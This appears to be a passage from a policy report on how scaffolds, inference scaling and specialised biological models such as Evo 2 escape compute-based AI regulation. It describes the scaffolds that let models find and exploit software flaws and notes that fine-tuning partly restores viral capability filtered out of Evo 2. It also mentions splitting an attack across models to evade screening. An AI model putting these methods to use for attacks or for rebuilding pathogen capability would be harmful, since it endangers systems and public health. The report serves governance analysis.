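Unlike fine-tuning, improving the software around a model uses no training compute, so a threshold based on training compute cannot capture the resulting gains. The size of these gains became a practical question in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and outside researchers tried to get similar results from publicly available models.

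### The scaffold behind Mythos Preview

Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple scaffold the model used. The scaffold puts a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. The model ranks the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the most promising. Each copy reads the code, guesses at a flaw and runs the program to test the guess. A final copy reviews the reports and throws out the trivial ones.

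A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. The worst was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

### Flaws in code already singled out

Within days, AISLE, a company that sells its own flaw-finding system, tested small models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system. The server copies part of a network message into a space with about 96 bytes left, without checking that it fits. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, reports that all eight models tested spotted the problem, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b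 worked out the whole chain of errors, but Alibaba's Qwen3 32B declared the code robust.

AISLE helped the models a lot by giving them only the function that contained the flaw, telling them that the data came from the network, and in some cases adding a hint, such as to consider what happens when a number grows too large and wraps around. The models answered a single question without tools. Fort calls the results an upper bound on what these models would do in an unaided search.

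A reader, Chase Brower, then gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this with six models, three times each. All six flagged the faulty version every time, but three also flagged the repaired version every time, and only gpt-oss-120b was right in every run. A model that called all code faulty would also have scored eight out of eight in the first test. The models calculated the remaining space correctly, so they weren't merely guessing, but a tool that cannot recognise safe code is of little use to someone with thousands of files to check.

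The security company Semgrep tested how much the narrowing mattered. It gave five models either the entire file or just the faulty function, with a plain request to find the flaw, and ran each test eight times. These are the results for four of the models on the FreeBSD flaw, from Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026):

| Model | Right flaw named first, whole file | Right flaw named first, function only |
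|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven of its eight whole-file attempts, though only after naming a wrong one. On the OpenBSD flaw, it missed the problem every time it was given the whole file, but understood most of it every time it was given only the function. Finding a flaw is a different task from recognising one in code that has already been picked out. But the gap in performance between the two tasks was about as wide for the strongest public models as for the open ones, and a scaffold can pick out the code to examine.

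### Cheap models across a whole codebase

Fort's next experiment, described in *System Over Model*, used software to do the narrowing. A short program called nano-analyzer passes every file in a codebase through three stages. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. A second request uses the briefing and some worked examples to look for flaws. Several rounds of sceptical review follow, in which the model can search the rest of the code, and another model settles doubtful cases.

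Inside the scaffold, gpt-oss-120b found the FreeBSD flaw in the 1,653-line file in three runs out of three, gpt-oss-20b in two and Qwen3 32B in one. On the repaired file, the six models AISLE tried raised one false alarm about this flaw in 18 runs. gpt-oss-20b showed the clearest gain, since it was wrong about the repaired code every time when asked directly and right every time inside the scaffold.

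AISLE then scanned FreeBSD's whole core, about 35,000 files, with the smallest model OpenAI offered at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. The team examined the 30 to 40 highest-confidence ones with coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. All the scans and experiments that weekend cost under $100 in model use. These finds are better evidence than the replay of a known flaw, because AISLE had written its prompts for this class of memory error and knew which flaw the replay should find. However, the method reliably detected only a handful of the OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's commercial system had found in 2025.

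clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent rerun in which a security trainer searched for the FreeBSD flaw among about 50 files, using two open models small enough for one consumer graphics card. Both missed it at first. Google's Gemma reported a safety check that wasn't in the code, and gpt-oss-20b dropped the finding after a split vote. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of the file containing the flaw, Gemma found it 17 times out of 17. gpt-oss-20b's review kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeats.

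False alarms were harder to get rid of. Gemma's run accepted 30 findings, and only one was a real defect, unrelated to the flaw in question. So clearbluejar added a stage that made the same model trace each finding back to an entry point and ask whether an attacker could reach it. This stage cut the 30 findings to five and kept the real FreeBSD flaw in all five trials. The whole exercise cost about $12.

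### Why attempts, checks and smaller steps add up

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a scaffold that samples 20 independent answers has a 64% chance of getting at least one correct answer, without changing the model. This only helps if something can recognise the correct answer, because picking one of the 20 at random still succeeds 5% of the time.

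Repetition suits hacking because a computer can do much of the checking. A scaffold can run a suspected attack and see whether the program crashes. Carlini and colleagues used a standard tool that reports illegal uses of memory, and had not yet seen a false positive from it. Checking a proposed biological protocol might take weeks of laboratory work, so repetition probably helps less there.

Real attempts are also not fully independent. A model might have a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is still 5%, but 20 attempts at each problem would solve only about 44% of the set, and no number of attempts could solve more than half.

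Checking a model's findings matters most when real flaws are rare. If five of 1,000 files are faulty, a model that catches 60% of the faulty files and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones produces three real findings and about 50 false ones. A second check that keeps 90% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones leaves roughly three real and five false, which a person can read in an afternoon.

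Dividing up the work helps models complete long tasks. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task in 11% of runs. A scaffold that checks every step and allows up to three tries raises the success rate to 99.2% per step and 92% for the whole task. This calculation assumes perfect checks, so real gains are smaller.

A strong model can pass some of its skill to a weaker one by writing software for it, without any training. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on four tests about what people in a story know and want. The strong models saw 5% of the questions and could not retrain the weaker model. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 49% to 91%. Most of the gain came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, sorting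 the questions by type and enforcing the answer format. On one of the tests, the strong models found rules that gave away the answers, so part of the improvement would not carry over to new problems.

The choice of scaffold also affects which problems a model can solve. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model solved 184 software problems under at least one of five scaffolds. It solved 147 with the best single scaffold, and only 52 were solved under all five. Anyone who tested the model with just one scaffold would have counted at least 37 solvable problems as beyond its ability.

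### What the stronger model added at Mozilla

Mozilla ran both weaker and stronger models in its own scaffold, on code its engineers knew well. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the sudden rise in security fixes to more capable models and much better techniques for directing them, but does not separate their contributions.

Earlier trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false alarms to be practical. After Anthropic sent its first set of bugs in February 2026, Mozilla built a scaffold on top of its existing test systems. The scaffold started many virtual machines, assigned each a file, and had the model write and run a test case to confirm every suspected bug. Other software removed duplicates and tracked the repairs. With Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, the scaffold already found many unknown flaws. When Mythos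 Preview became available, Mozilla could use it in the same scaffold immediately.

Of the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed in April, Mythos Preview found about 308 and other models in the same scaffold found about 37. In February and March, Mozilla had fixed 60 to 70 a month from all sources. The stronger model seems to have made a large difference, but the comparison is rough because Mozilla kept improving the scaffold and doesn't say how much computing time each model got.

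The difference was largest in turning flaws into attacks. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 wrote a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview 181 times. In a scaffold built by the internet company Cloudflare, other frontier models found many of the same bugs as Mythos Preview but stopped before combining them into a single serious attack. None of AISLE's small models reproduced the most inventive step of the FreeBSD attack, delivering the attack in 15 separate messages, but Fort gave them no tools to try things out.

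In April 2026, a good scaffold brought small models close to frontier models at finding some kinds of flaw, but they remained well behind at exploiting flaws. Four months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, but that took more training as well as a better scaffold.

### Scaffold and model measured separately

Several researchers have tried to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's by running the same models in different scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, the second had it plan first and then act, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. For Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of scaffold changed the score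 on the harder questions by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures lowers it to 14. The simplest scaffold also used a different web browser, so the gap comes partly from the tools.

The same model can score very differently depending on its scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which GPT-5 scored 46% with one scaffold and 12% with another, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific problems, a better scaffold added 11 points to one model's score, while switching models within the same scaffold changed the score by 5 to 6 points.

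In other measurements, however, scaffolds affected results less than the choice of model did. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in results and the scaffold explained 0.3%, while most of the rest came from differences between tasks and from chance. The scaffold mainly changed token use. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. Across a wide set of benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds.

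These results are consistent if the biggest gains come from replacing a scaffold that suits the task badly. The programming scaffolds were all competent, so swapping them changed little. The leaderboard compared a specialised scaffold with a general one. A regulator could reasonably conclude that any decent scaffold gets most of the available performance on familiar tasks such as programming, while a poor one on an unfamiliar task can hide most of what a model can do.

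### Whether the frontier stays ahead

Heim and Koessler's reply about post-training, that large models gain from the same techniques as small ones, also applies to scaffolds, and much of the evidence supports it. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Mozilla similarly found that a scaffold built around a public model became far more productive with Mythos Preview.

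There is also evidence that scaffolds help weaker models catch up with stronger ones. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini gained more from scaffolds than the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores on a programming test ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Some of this difference is expected, because a model near the top of a test has less room to improve. But larger models may also be able to do without a scaffold what smaller models need one to do. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that models trained to imitate a scaffolded model of their own size performed worse than it did, while larger models trained the same way could match it.

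The frontier probably does stay ahead in most respects, then, but a small model in a scaffold can still become dangerous without catching up.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A threshold counts training compute, so it is useful to express the gain from scaffolds in the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, did this with a measure they called the compute-equivalent gain:

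compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute an unassisted model would need to match the assisted one. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40% on a test alone and 55% with a web browser. If a model without a browser needs 5 × 10^24 FLOP to score 55%, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues calculated the gain from other researchers' published results. Most techniques came out above 5 and many above 20, which is where the range quoted by Heim and Koessler comes from. These are some of the figures, each for a particular test or group of tests:

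| Technique | Gain | One-time training, as share of original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Answering questions with a web browser | over 13 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step when asked to | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Agents that divide tasks and keep a memory | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
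| Rating 100 candidate answers and choosing the best | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

With a gain of 5 on a given task, the invented model from earlier sections, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the European threshold. The comparison holds only for that task, because a technique such as giving the model a calculator improves arithmetic and little else, while extra training tends to improve everything. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and did not know how far the gains add up when someone combines techniques. Their examples also come from models that are now very old.

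Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training to match o1 on PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and model pairs, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range from one to a hundred. In the Claude models, training to reason and longer thinking at the time of use contributed about equally to the improvement. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had likely used less than 20% more training compute, so a threshold based on training compute would barely have reflected the change.

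The gain from a technique may also depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, so an improved training method might cut the compute needed by a factor of two in a small run and by far more in a large one. A regulator converting scaffolds into FLOP would need a different conversion factor for each task and model size, which is too complicated for a legal threshold.

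### Longer thinking in place of more training

The philosopher Toby Ord considered what would happen to regulation if developers improved their models mainly with inference compute. In work he cites, ten times more inference often helped as much as 3 to 10 times more training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb in powers of ten:

effective training = training + 0.7 × extra inference

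By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP. That is far above both the European and the American thresholds, though the model's actual training compute is far below them. The invented model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would need only about twice its usual inference to match an unassisted model at the European threshold, and about 56 times to match one at the American threshold.

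Ord warns against relying on the formula. Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to verify, such as those in mathematics and programming, and with problems that take people a long time to solve. Many methods also reach a plateau beyond which more computation adds nothing, although developers were raising these plateaus quickly when he wrote.

The cost of inference is a partial safeguard. A user who needs 100 times the inference pays for it on every task, which makes open-weight models less attractive, and in Ord's view less dangerous, than if all the ability came from training. But attackers can spend heavily on a few valuable targets, and Ord expects the first problems to come from very large amounts of inference on a small number of important tasks.

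Including inference in a compute threshold is legally difficult because inference depends on the user, so the law would have to identify dangerous uses of a model rather than dangerous models. Ord mentions a possible compromise that would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above a lower line such as 10^24 if their developers have trained them to benefit from long thinking. He admits that this is more complicated and less clear-cut. The compromise would have covered DeepSeek's R1, but nearly every serious model can now reason at length, so the second condition would amount to a threshold of 10^24 and bring in more small developers.

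### Tests that fall short of a model's ability

If the strictest duties depend on test results instead, a model's tier depends on the quality of the test. A law might, for example, impose those duties on any model that scores above 40% on that leaderboard's tasks. GPT-5 would then be in the strict tier with one scaffold and far below the threshold with the other.

Capability tests mostly err by underestimating a model. Contamination and faulty grading can inflate a score, but otherwise a model cannot score above its ability and can easily score below it. Researchers therefore tend to treat scores as lower bounds. Starace notes that the evaluator METR does so when measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, and that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting the scaffolds for two of its models and less effort on the others. Starace also cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet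 solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62% with a lot.

Refusals can hide even more of a model's capability, as they did when gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a biology test. A developer who wants to stay in a lower tier has an incentive to choose an undemanding test, and a regulator who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model is weak or the test made little effort to draw out its capabilities.

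Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which protections start at a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one to leave room for later improvements. If a typical scaffold adds 15 points to a score and the danger begins at 60%, the protections would start at 45%. Choosing the size of the buffer is hard because measured gains range from almost nothing to nearly 50 points. Developers have not been precise about the size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy 25% for its treatment of improvements after training. The company promised in the policy to account for the uncertainty but did not say how large a margin it left.

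### Who answers for a scaffold

Suppose one company publishes a model, a programmer in another country publishes a scaffold, and a third person combines them on rented chips to attack a bank. The attacker has committed a crime, but the rules for models barely cover the other two. The Commission's one-third criterion counts training compute, and a scaffold uses none, so the criterion would never make the programmer a provider. A strict-tier developer's continuing duty to assess risks could reasonably include other people's scaffolds, but below that tier nobody has to consider the combination. An attacker can also split a job among several models so that no single one receives a request that looks dangerous.

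In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews the European threshold, the former American threshold and British plans for frontier rules, and finds that none imposes any duty tied to inference. Ansari treats scaffold builders as separate from developers, deployers and users because each group can cause harm in a different way. The paper also lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after training. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but they mostly depend on a cooperative company running the model, so they are much less effective when people run open-weight models on their own machines.

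Regulating scaffold builders directly could hinder useful work. Mozilla's scaffold and AISLE's free scanner help defenders, and software that makes a model check its own work is useful for almost anything. Work that Ansari cites on these downstream developers recommends starting with voluntary guidance and duties for the model's original developer. Another proposal would have cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computation, as banks do with theirs. This proposal was designed for training runs, which are few and large, and would be much harder to apply to millions of small requests.

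Testing whole systems looks more practical. *DeltaScience* concludes that evaluations should test a specific version of a model together with a specific version of a scaffold, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* calls for reporting which scaffold produced each result. Both papers focus on fair comparisons between products, but a regulator could do the same in safety tests. It could run each strong model below the compute threshold in a few of the best public scaffolds, with a fixed budget and several attempts per task, and publish the set-up along with the score.

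Such a test would miss private scaffolds and ones that don't exist yet, so the regulator would have to repeat it when a much better scaffold appears. Even for an open-weight model already in circulation, defenders could use a bad result to decide what to prepare for. Testing with public scaffolds would have a modest cost. AISLE's scans used under $100 of computation, and the larger expense would be skilled labor, since METR needed weeks of it to fit a scaffold to a model.

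## Evo 2 and other specialised biological models

Biological sequence models learn from the letters of DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text and code, and they fit badly into rules that lawmakers wrote with chatbots in mind. Evo 2 is one of the largest. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre in California, built it with Stanford, the chip company Nvidia and others, and gave away the weights, code and training data. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the largest version has 40.3 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA.

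### What a sequence model does

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Given a sequence of up to a million of these letters, Evo 2 predicts the probability of each possible next letter, much as the model behind a chatbot does with pieces of words. It was trained to do this on genomes from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, without labels showing where genes begin or what they do.

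The probabilities are useful because organisms with badly damaged genes tend not to leave descendants, so harmful mutations are rare in the genomes that scientists collect. A researcher can therefore score a mutation by how much it lowers the probability of the sequence:

score = log10(probability with the mutation) − log10(probability without it)

If a mutation makes the sequence a thousand times less probable, the score is −3, which suggests that the mutation is harmful. Brixi and colleagues used these scores to predict the effects of mutations in many species. They also used Evo 2's internal activity to build a classifier for variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, that did better than earlier methods. Such predictions could help a doctor whose patient carries a variant that nobody has studied.

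Evo 2 can also write DNA, one letter at a time. When researchers gave it the start of the genome of a very small bacterium, it wrote about 600,000 more letters. Nearly 70% of the genes in the result resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for its predecessor, Evo 1. The researchers checked these genes only with software, and nobody tried to grow the bacterium. But scientists have since used the two models to write genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory, according to the review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

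Developers can train chatbots to refuse some requests made in English, but Evo 2 receives only a string of DNA letters, which doesn't show whether the user wants to design a vaccine or a weapon. Chan and colleagues conclude that refusal training transfers poorly to models like Evo 2, so most of the protection has to come from controls outside the model.

### Below the threshold and outside the definition

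The usual formula gives Evo 2's training compute as 6 × (4.03 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the figure Brixi and colleagues report. This is about two thirds of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, less than a quarter of the European threshold of 10^25, and about one forty-fourth of the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. Other biological models used even less compute. The figure below for the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 comes from the same formula, and the others are Brixi and colleagues' estimates.

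| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22.5 times | 22.5% |
| ESM3, largest version (proteins) | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10.7 times | 10.7% |
| xTrimo, largest version (proteins) | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6 times | 6% |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 9.4 × 10^22 | 0.94 times | 0.9% |
| Evo 1 | 1.26 × 10^22 | 0.13 times | 0.1% |

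The Commission could still designate an individual chatbot that falls below the European threshold. But Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, and Evo 2 probably isn't one. Its training compute is far above the 10^23 FLOP line in the Commission's guidelines, but under those guidelines a general-purpose model is also expected to generate text, images or video, and Evo 2 doesn't. A lawyer could argue that Evo 2 is general within biology, since it handles genes, RNA and whole genomes without special training for each. But the Act's definition depends on a wide range of tasks, and Evo 2 is unlikely to meet it because its tasks are all in biology.

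Evo 2 is therefore excluded from the strict tier for two separate reasons, and fixing only one would not bring it in. If the Commission lowered its compute threshold to 10^24 FLOP, the tier would cover DeepSeek-V3 but still not Evo 2.

### The American threshold of 10^23

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with both problems. It set a general threshold of 10^26 operations for training and a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, even if they weren't good at anything else. Evo 2's training compute was more than 22 times the lower threshold. The order's reporting requirements would have applied to Evo 2, though the order would not have stopped anyone from publishing it.

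President Trump revoked the order, and with it the threshold, a few weeks before the Evo 2 team announced its model in February 2025 (the date given in *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*). The threshold fitted Evo 2 almost perfectly. Neither the EU Act nor the two state laws contain a replacement.

The biological threshold of 10^23 was a much better filter for risky biological tools than 10^25, but it still selected models by size. The 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 would have fallen 6% short of it, and Evo 1, which contributed to the working bacteriophages, would have fallen far short. Small tools built for one purpose can also beat large general ones at tasks involving viruses, so Halstead warns in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that compute thresholds may fail to identify the riskiest biological tools.

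### The viruses left out of Evo 2's training

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) out of its training data, though no rule required this. Their tests suggested that the exclusion worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of such viruses, its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in human viruses, and the proteins it generated for those viruses were close to random. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might get around the exclusion.

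Later studies found that it can, at least in part. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on data from harmful human viruses and tested it on viruses it had not seen. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between. It is 4 for blind guessing among four letters and 1 for certainty. The median fell from 3.83 to 3.55, which was a small improvement and not significantly better than the result for a comparison model fine-tuned on bacteriophages.

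Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could pick out mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 evade antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59 and the original did no better than chance. A tool designed for this task scored 0.8, so a malicious user would have had little reason to use the fine-tuned Evo 2 instead. The researchers did not test the model's ability to write viral sequences, which might matter more.

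Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that filtering the data "may not be particularly effective" on its own. In their experiments, the recovered ability carried over to closely related viruses, but much less to more distant ones.

Neither group could tell how much ability the exclusion had removed, because nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, avoided this problem by training protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering weakened the models on viral proteins and barely affected their performance on other proteins. The loss grew with model size, because filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered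 ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

That result favours filtering, since the protection was strongest where the unfiltered model would have been most capable. But further training on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a price an individual could afford even for the largest model. These models were much smaller than Evo 2, and the cost of this training rose with model size, so fully undoing the filtering in a larger model may be harder.

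Filtering still has some value. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, it slows or deters misuse without blocking it, because retraining has historically taken time and skill. Coding agents may now supply some of that skill. A survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

### An index of more than a thousand tools

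*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, tried to work out which biological AI tools deserve attention. The two organisations defined eight categories, including protein engineering, genome design and the automation of experiments, then searched for tools and shortlisted the most advanced. For each shortlisted tool, they recorded when and where it had appeared and what stage of a misuse attempt it might assist. They also rated its capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score.

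The search turned up 1,131 tools by Zakaria's count and 1,107 by that of Chan and colleagues, from 76 countries. Developers had released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The shortlist had 57 tools from 24 countries:

| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

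Of the 57 tools, 82.5% had at least one open component, and eight of the 13 rated Red (61.5%) were fully open source. The second figure partly reflects the scoring method, which counts availability and so pushes open tools towards Red. However, Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people can get it, so developers evidently were not keeping the more dangerous tools to themselves.

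The index sorts tools by informed judgement, and a Red rating doesn't establish that anyone could do harm with the tool. It also goes out of date quickly. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* says that existing assessments are mostly static and descriptive, and describes a continuously updated successor that RAND is still developing. The observatory will have a public website with summaries, more detailed pages for trusted governments, and a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools. RAND's *terrorism risk management* page dates the project to 1 June 2026. If it works as planned, a regulator could use it to choose which tools to test, regardless of their training compute.

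### How much the tools add to the danger

To turn a dangerous sequence into a pathogen, somebody has to obtain the DNA, get it to function in living cells, and test and produce the result. This takes equipment and practical skill that people mostly learn through laboratory work. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. They also report that DNA generated by Evo 2 often lacks the large-scale organisation of natural genomes, and that the working bacteriophages designed with it closely resembled known ones.

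The best evidence on practical skill comes from studies of chatbots. In a randomised study of 153 people that Chan and colleagues describe, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to work with viruses, although they got somewhat further with the intermediate steps. On computer-based biology tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to a later analysis, the laboratory studies exaggerate the barrier that practical skill poses. None of these studies measured how much a sequence model helps a trained biologist, the person most able to use one.

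That might change if general AI agents learn to operate the specialised tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, raises the concern that agents could reduce the expertise such tools demand. The gap in frontier-only oversight would then affect frontier models too, because a closed agent can call an open biological tool that no regulator has examined.

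Experts disagree about how much these risks matter. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concludes that much of the research is speculative and that the tools available at the time posed no immediate risk. Halstead thinks biological tools may pose greater risks than chatbots. A spring 2026 survey by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found steady, incremental progress in the tools since its previous survey that March. On this evidence, a catastrophe made possible by a sequence model looks unlikely in the near term, but it would be severe enough to justify inspecting a few of the tools.

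Specialised biological models already bring large benefits. During the pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus would change and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out that bacteriophages could treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Even excluding data on human viruses has a drawback, because it makes a model less useful for designing vaccines against them. Requiring a thousand mostly academic teams to file the same paperwork as a frontier company would probably cause more deaths than it prevented.

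### Rules based on training data

The 2023 order's biological threshold already depended partly on training data. A stricter version would drop the compute condition and cover any model trained on certain sequences, such as those from viruses that infect people. *The time window before biological AI spreads* uses Evo 2 to argue that the mix of training data shapes what a model can do, and that evaluators should account for what the model might gain from more biological data.

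Such a trigger would catch Black and colleagues' altered model, which every compute threshold misses. It would not catch Evo 2 as released, because the developers left the relevant data out. Exempting Evo 2 would be a fair reward for that caution if the missing ability could not be restored. Because further training can restore some of it, a sensible rule would also ask developers of the most capable open models to test, before release, how much comes back.

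The law would also have to define which data count. Maiwald and colleagues used nested groups ranging from all viruses down to a single kind of influenza. A broad definition would burden ordinary virology, while a list of a few notorious pathogens would miss their relatives, from which a model can learn much of the same biology.

Another approach is to restrict the data themselves. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reviews proposals to limit access to future pathogen genomes, and the objections to them. The World Health Organization considers sharing these genomes crucial for detecting and fighting epidemics, and some experts doubt that withholding them would help much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Restrictions also cannot withdraw data that are already public. They make most sense for a small amount of new and unusually sensitive data, which approved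 researchers could still use.

### Access to the tools

Developers can also restrict who uses a finished tool. Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. NTI has published a voluntary framework for wider use, with risk levels, matching tiers of access and checks that users are legitimate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) considers whether Britain should require risk assessments and access limits for the riskiest tools, or start with voluntary guidelines written with industry.

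An August 2026 RAND report also recommends protecting biological tools and datasets, as one of nine measures against AI-enabled bioweapons, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Such advice comes too late for Evo 2, because anyone can already get a copy.

### Screening orders for DNA

The last check comes when a customer orders the DNA needed to turn a digital design into a physical substance. The company making the DNA can compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is and why they want it. This screening works the same way whether the design came from Evo 2, a much smaller tool or a textbook, so nobody has to predict which model is dangerous.

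Most screening looks for similarity to known threats, a growing weakness because AI can change a protein's sequence while keeping its function. Researchers showed that existing software missed some redesigned proteins of concern. They warned the screening companies before publishing, and updated software caught far more. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* notes that the main US list of regulated agents has only 63 entries, so screening against lists alone will probably miss new designs. Better systems would also assess what a sequence is likely to do and let companies share warnings about suspicious orders.

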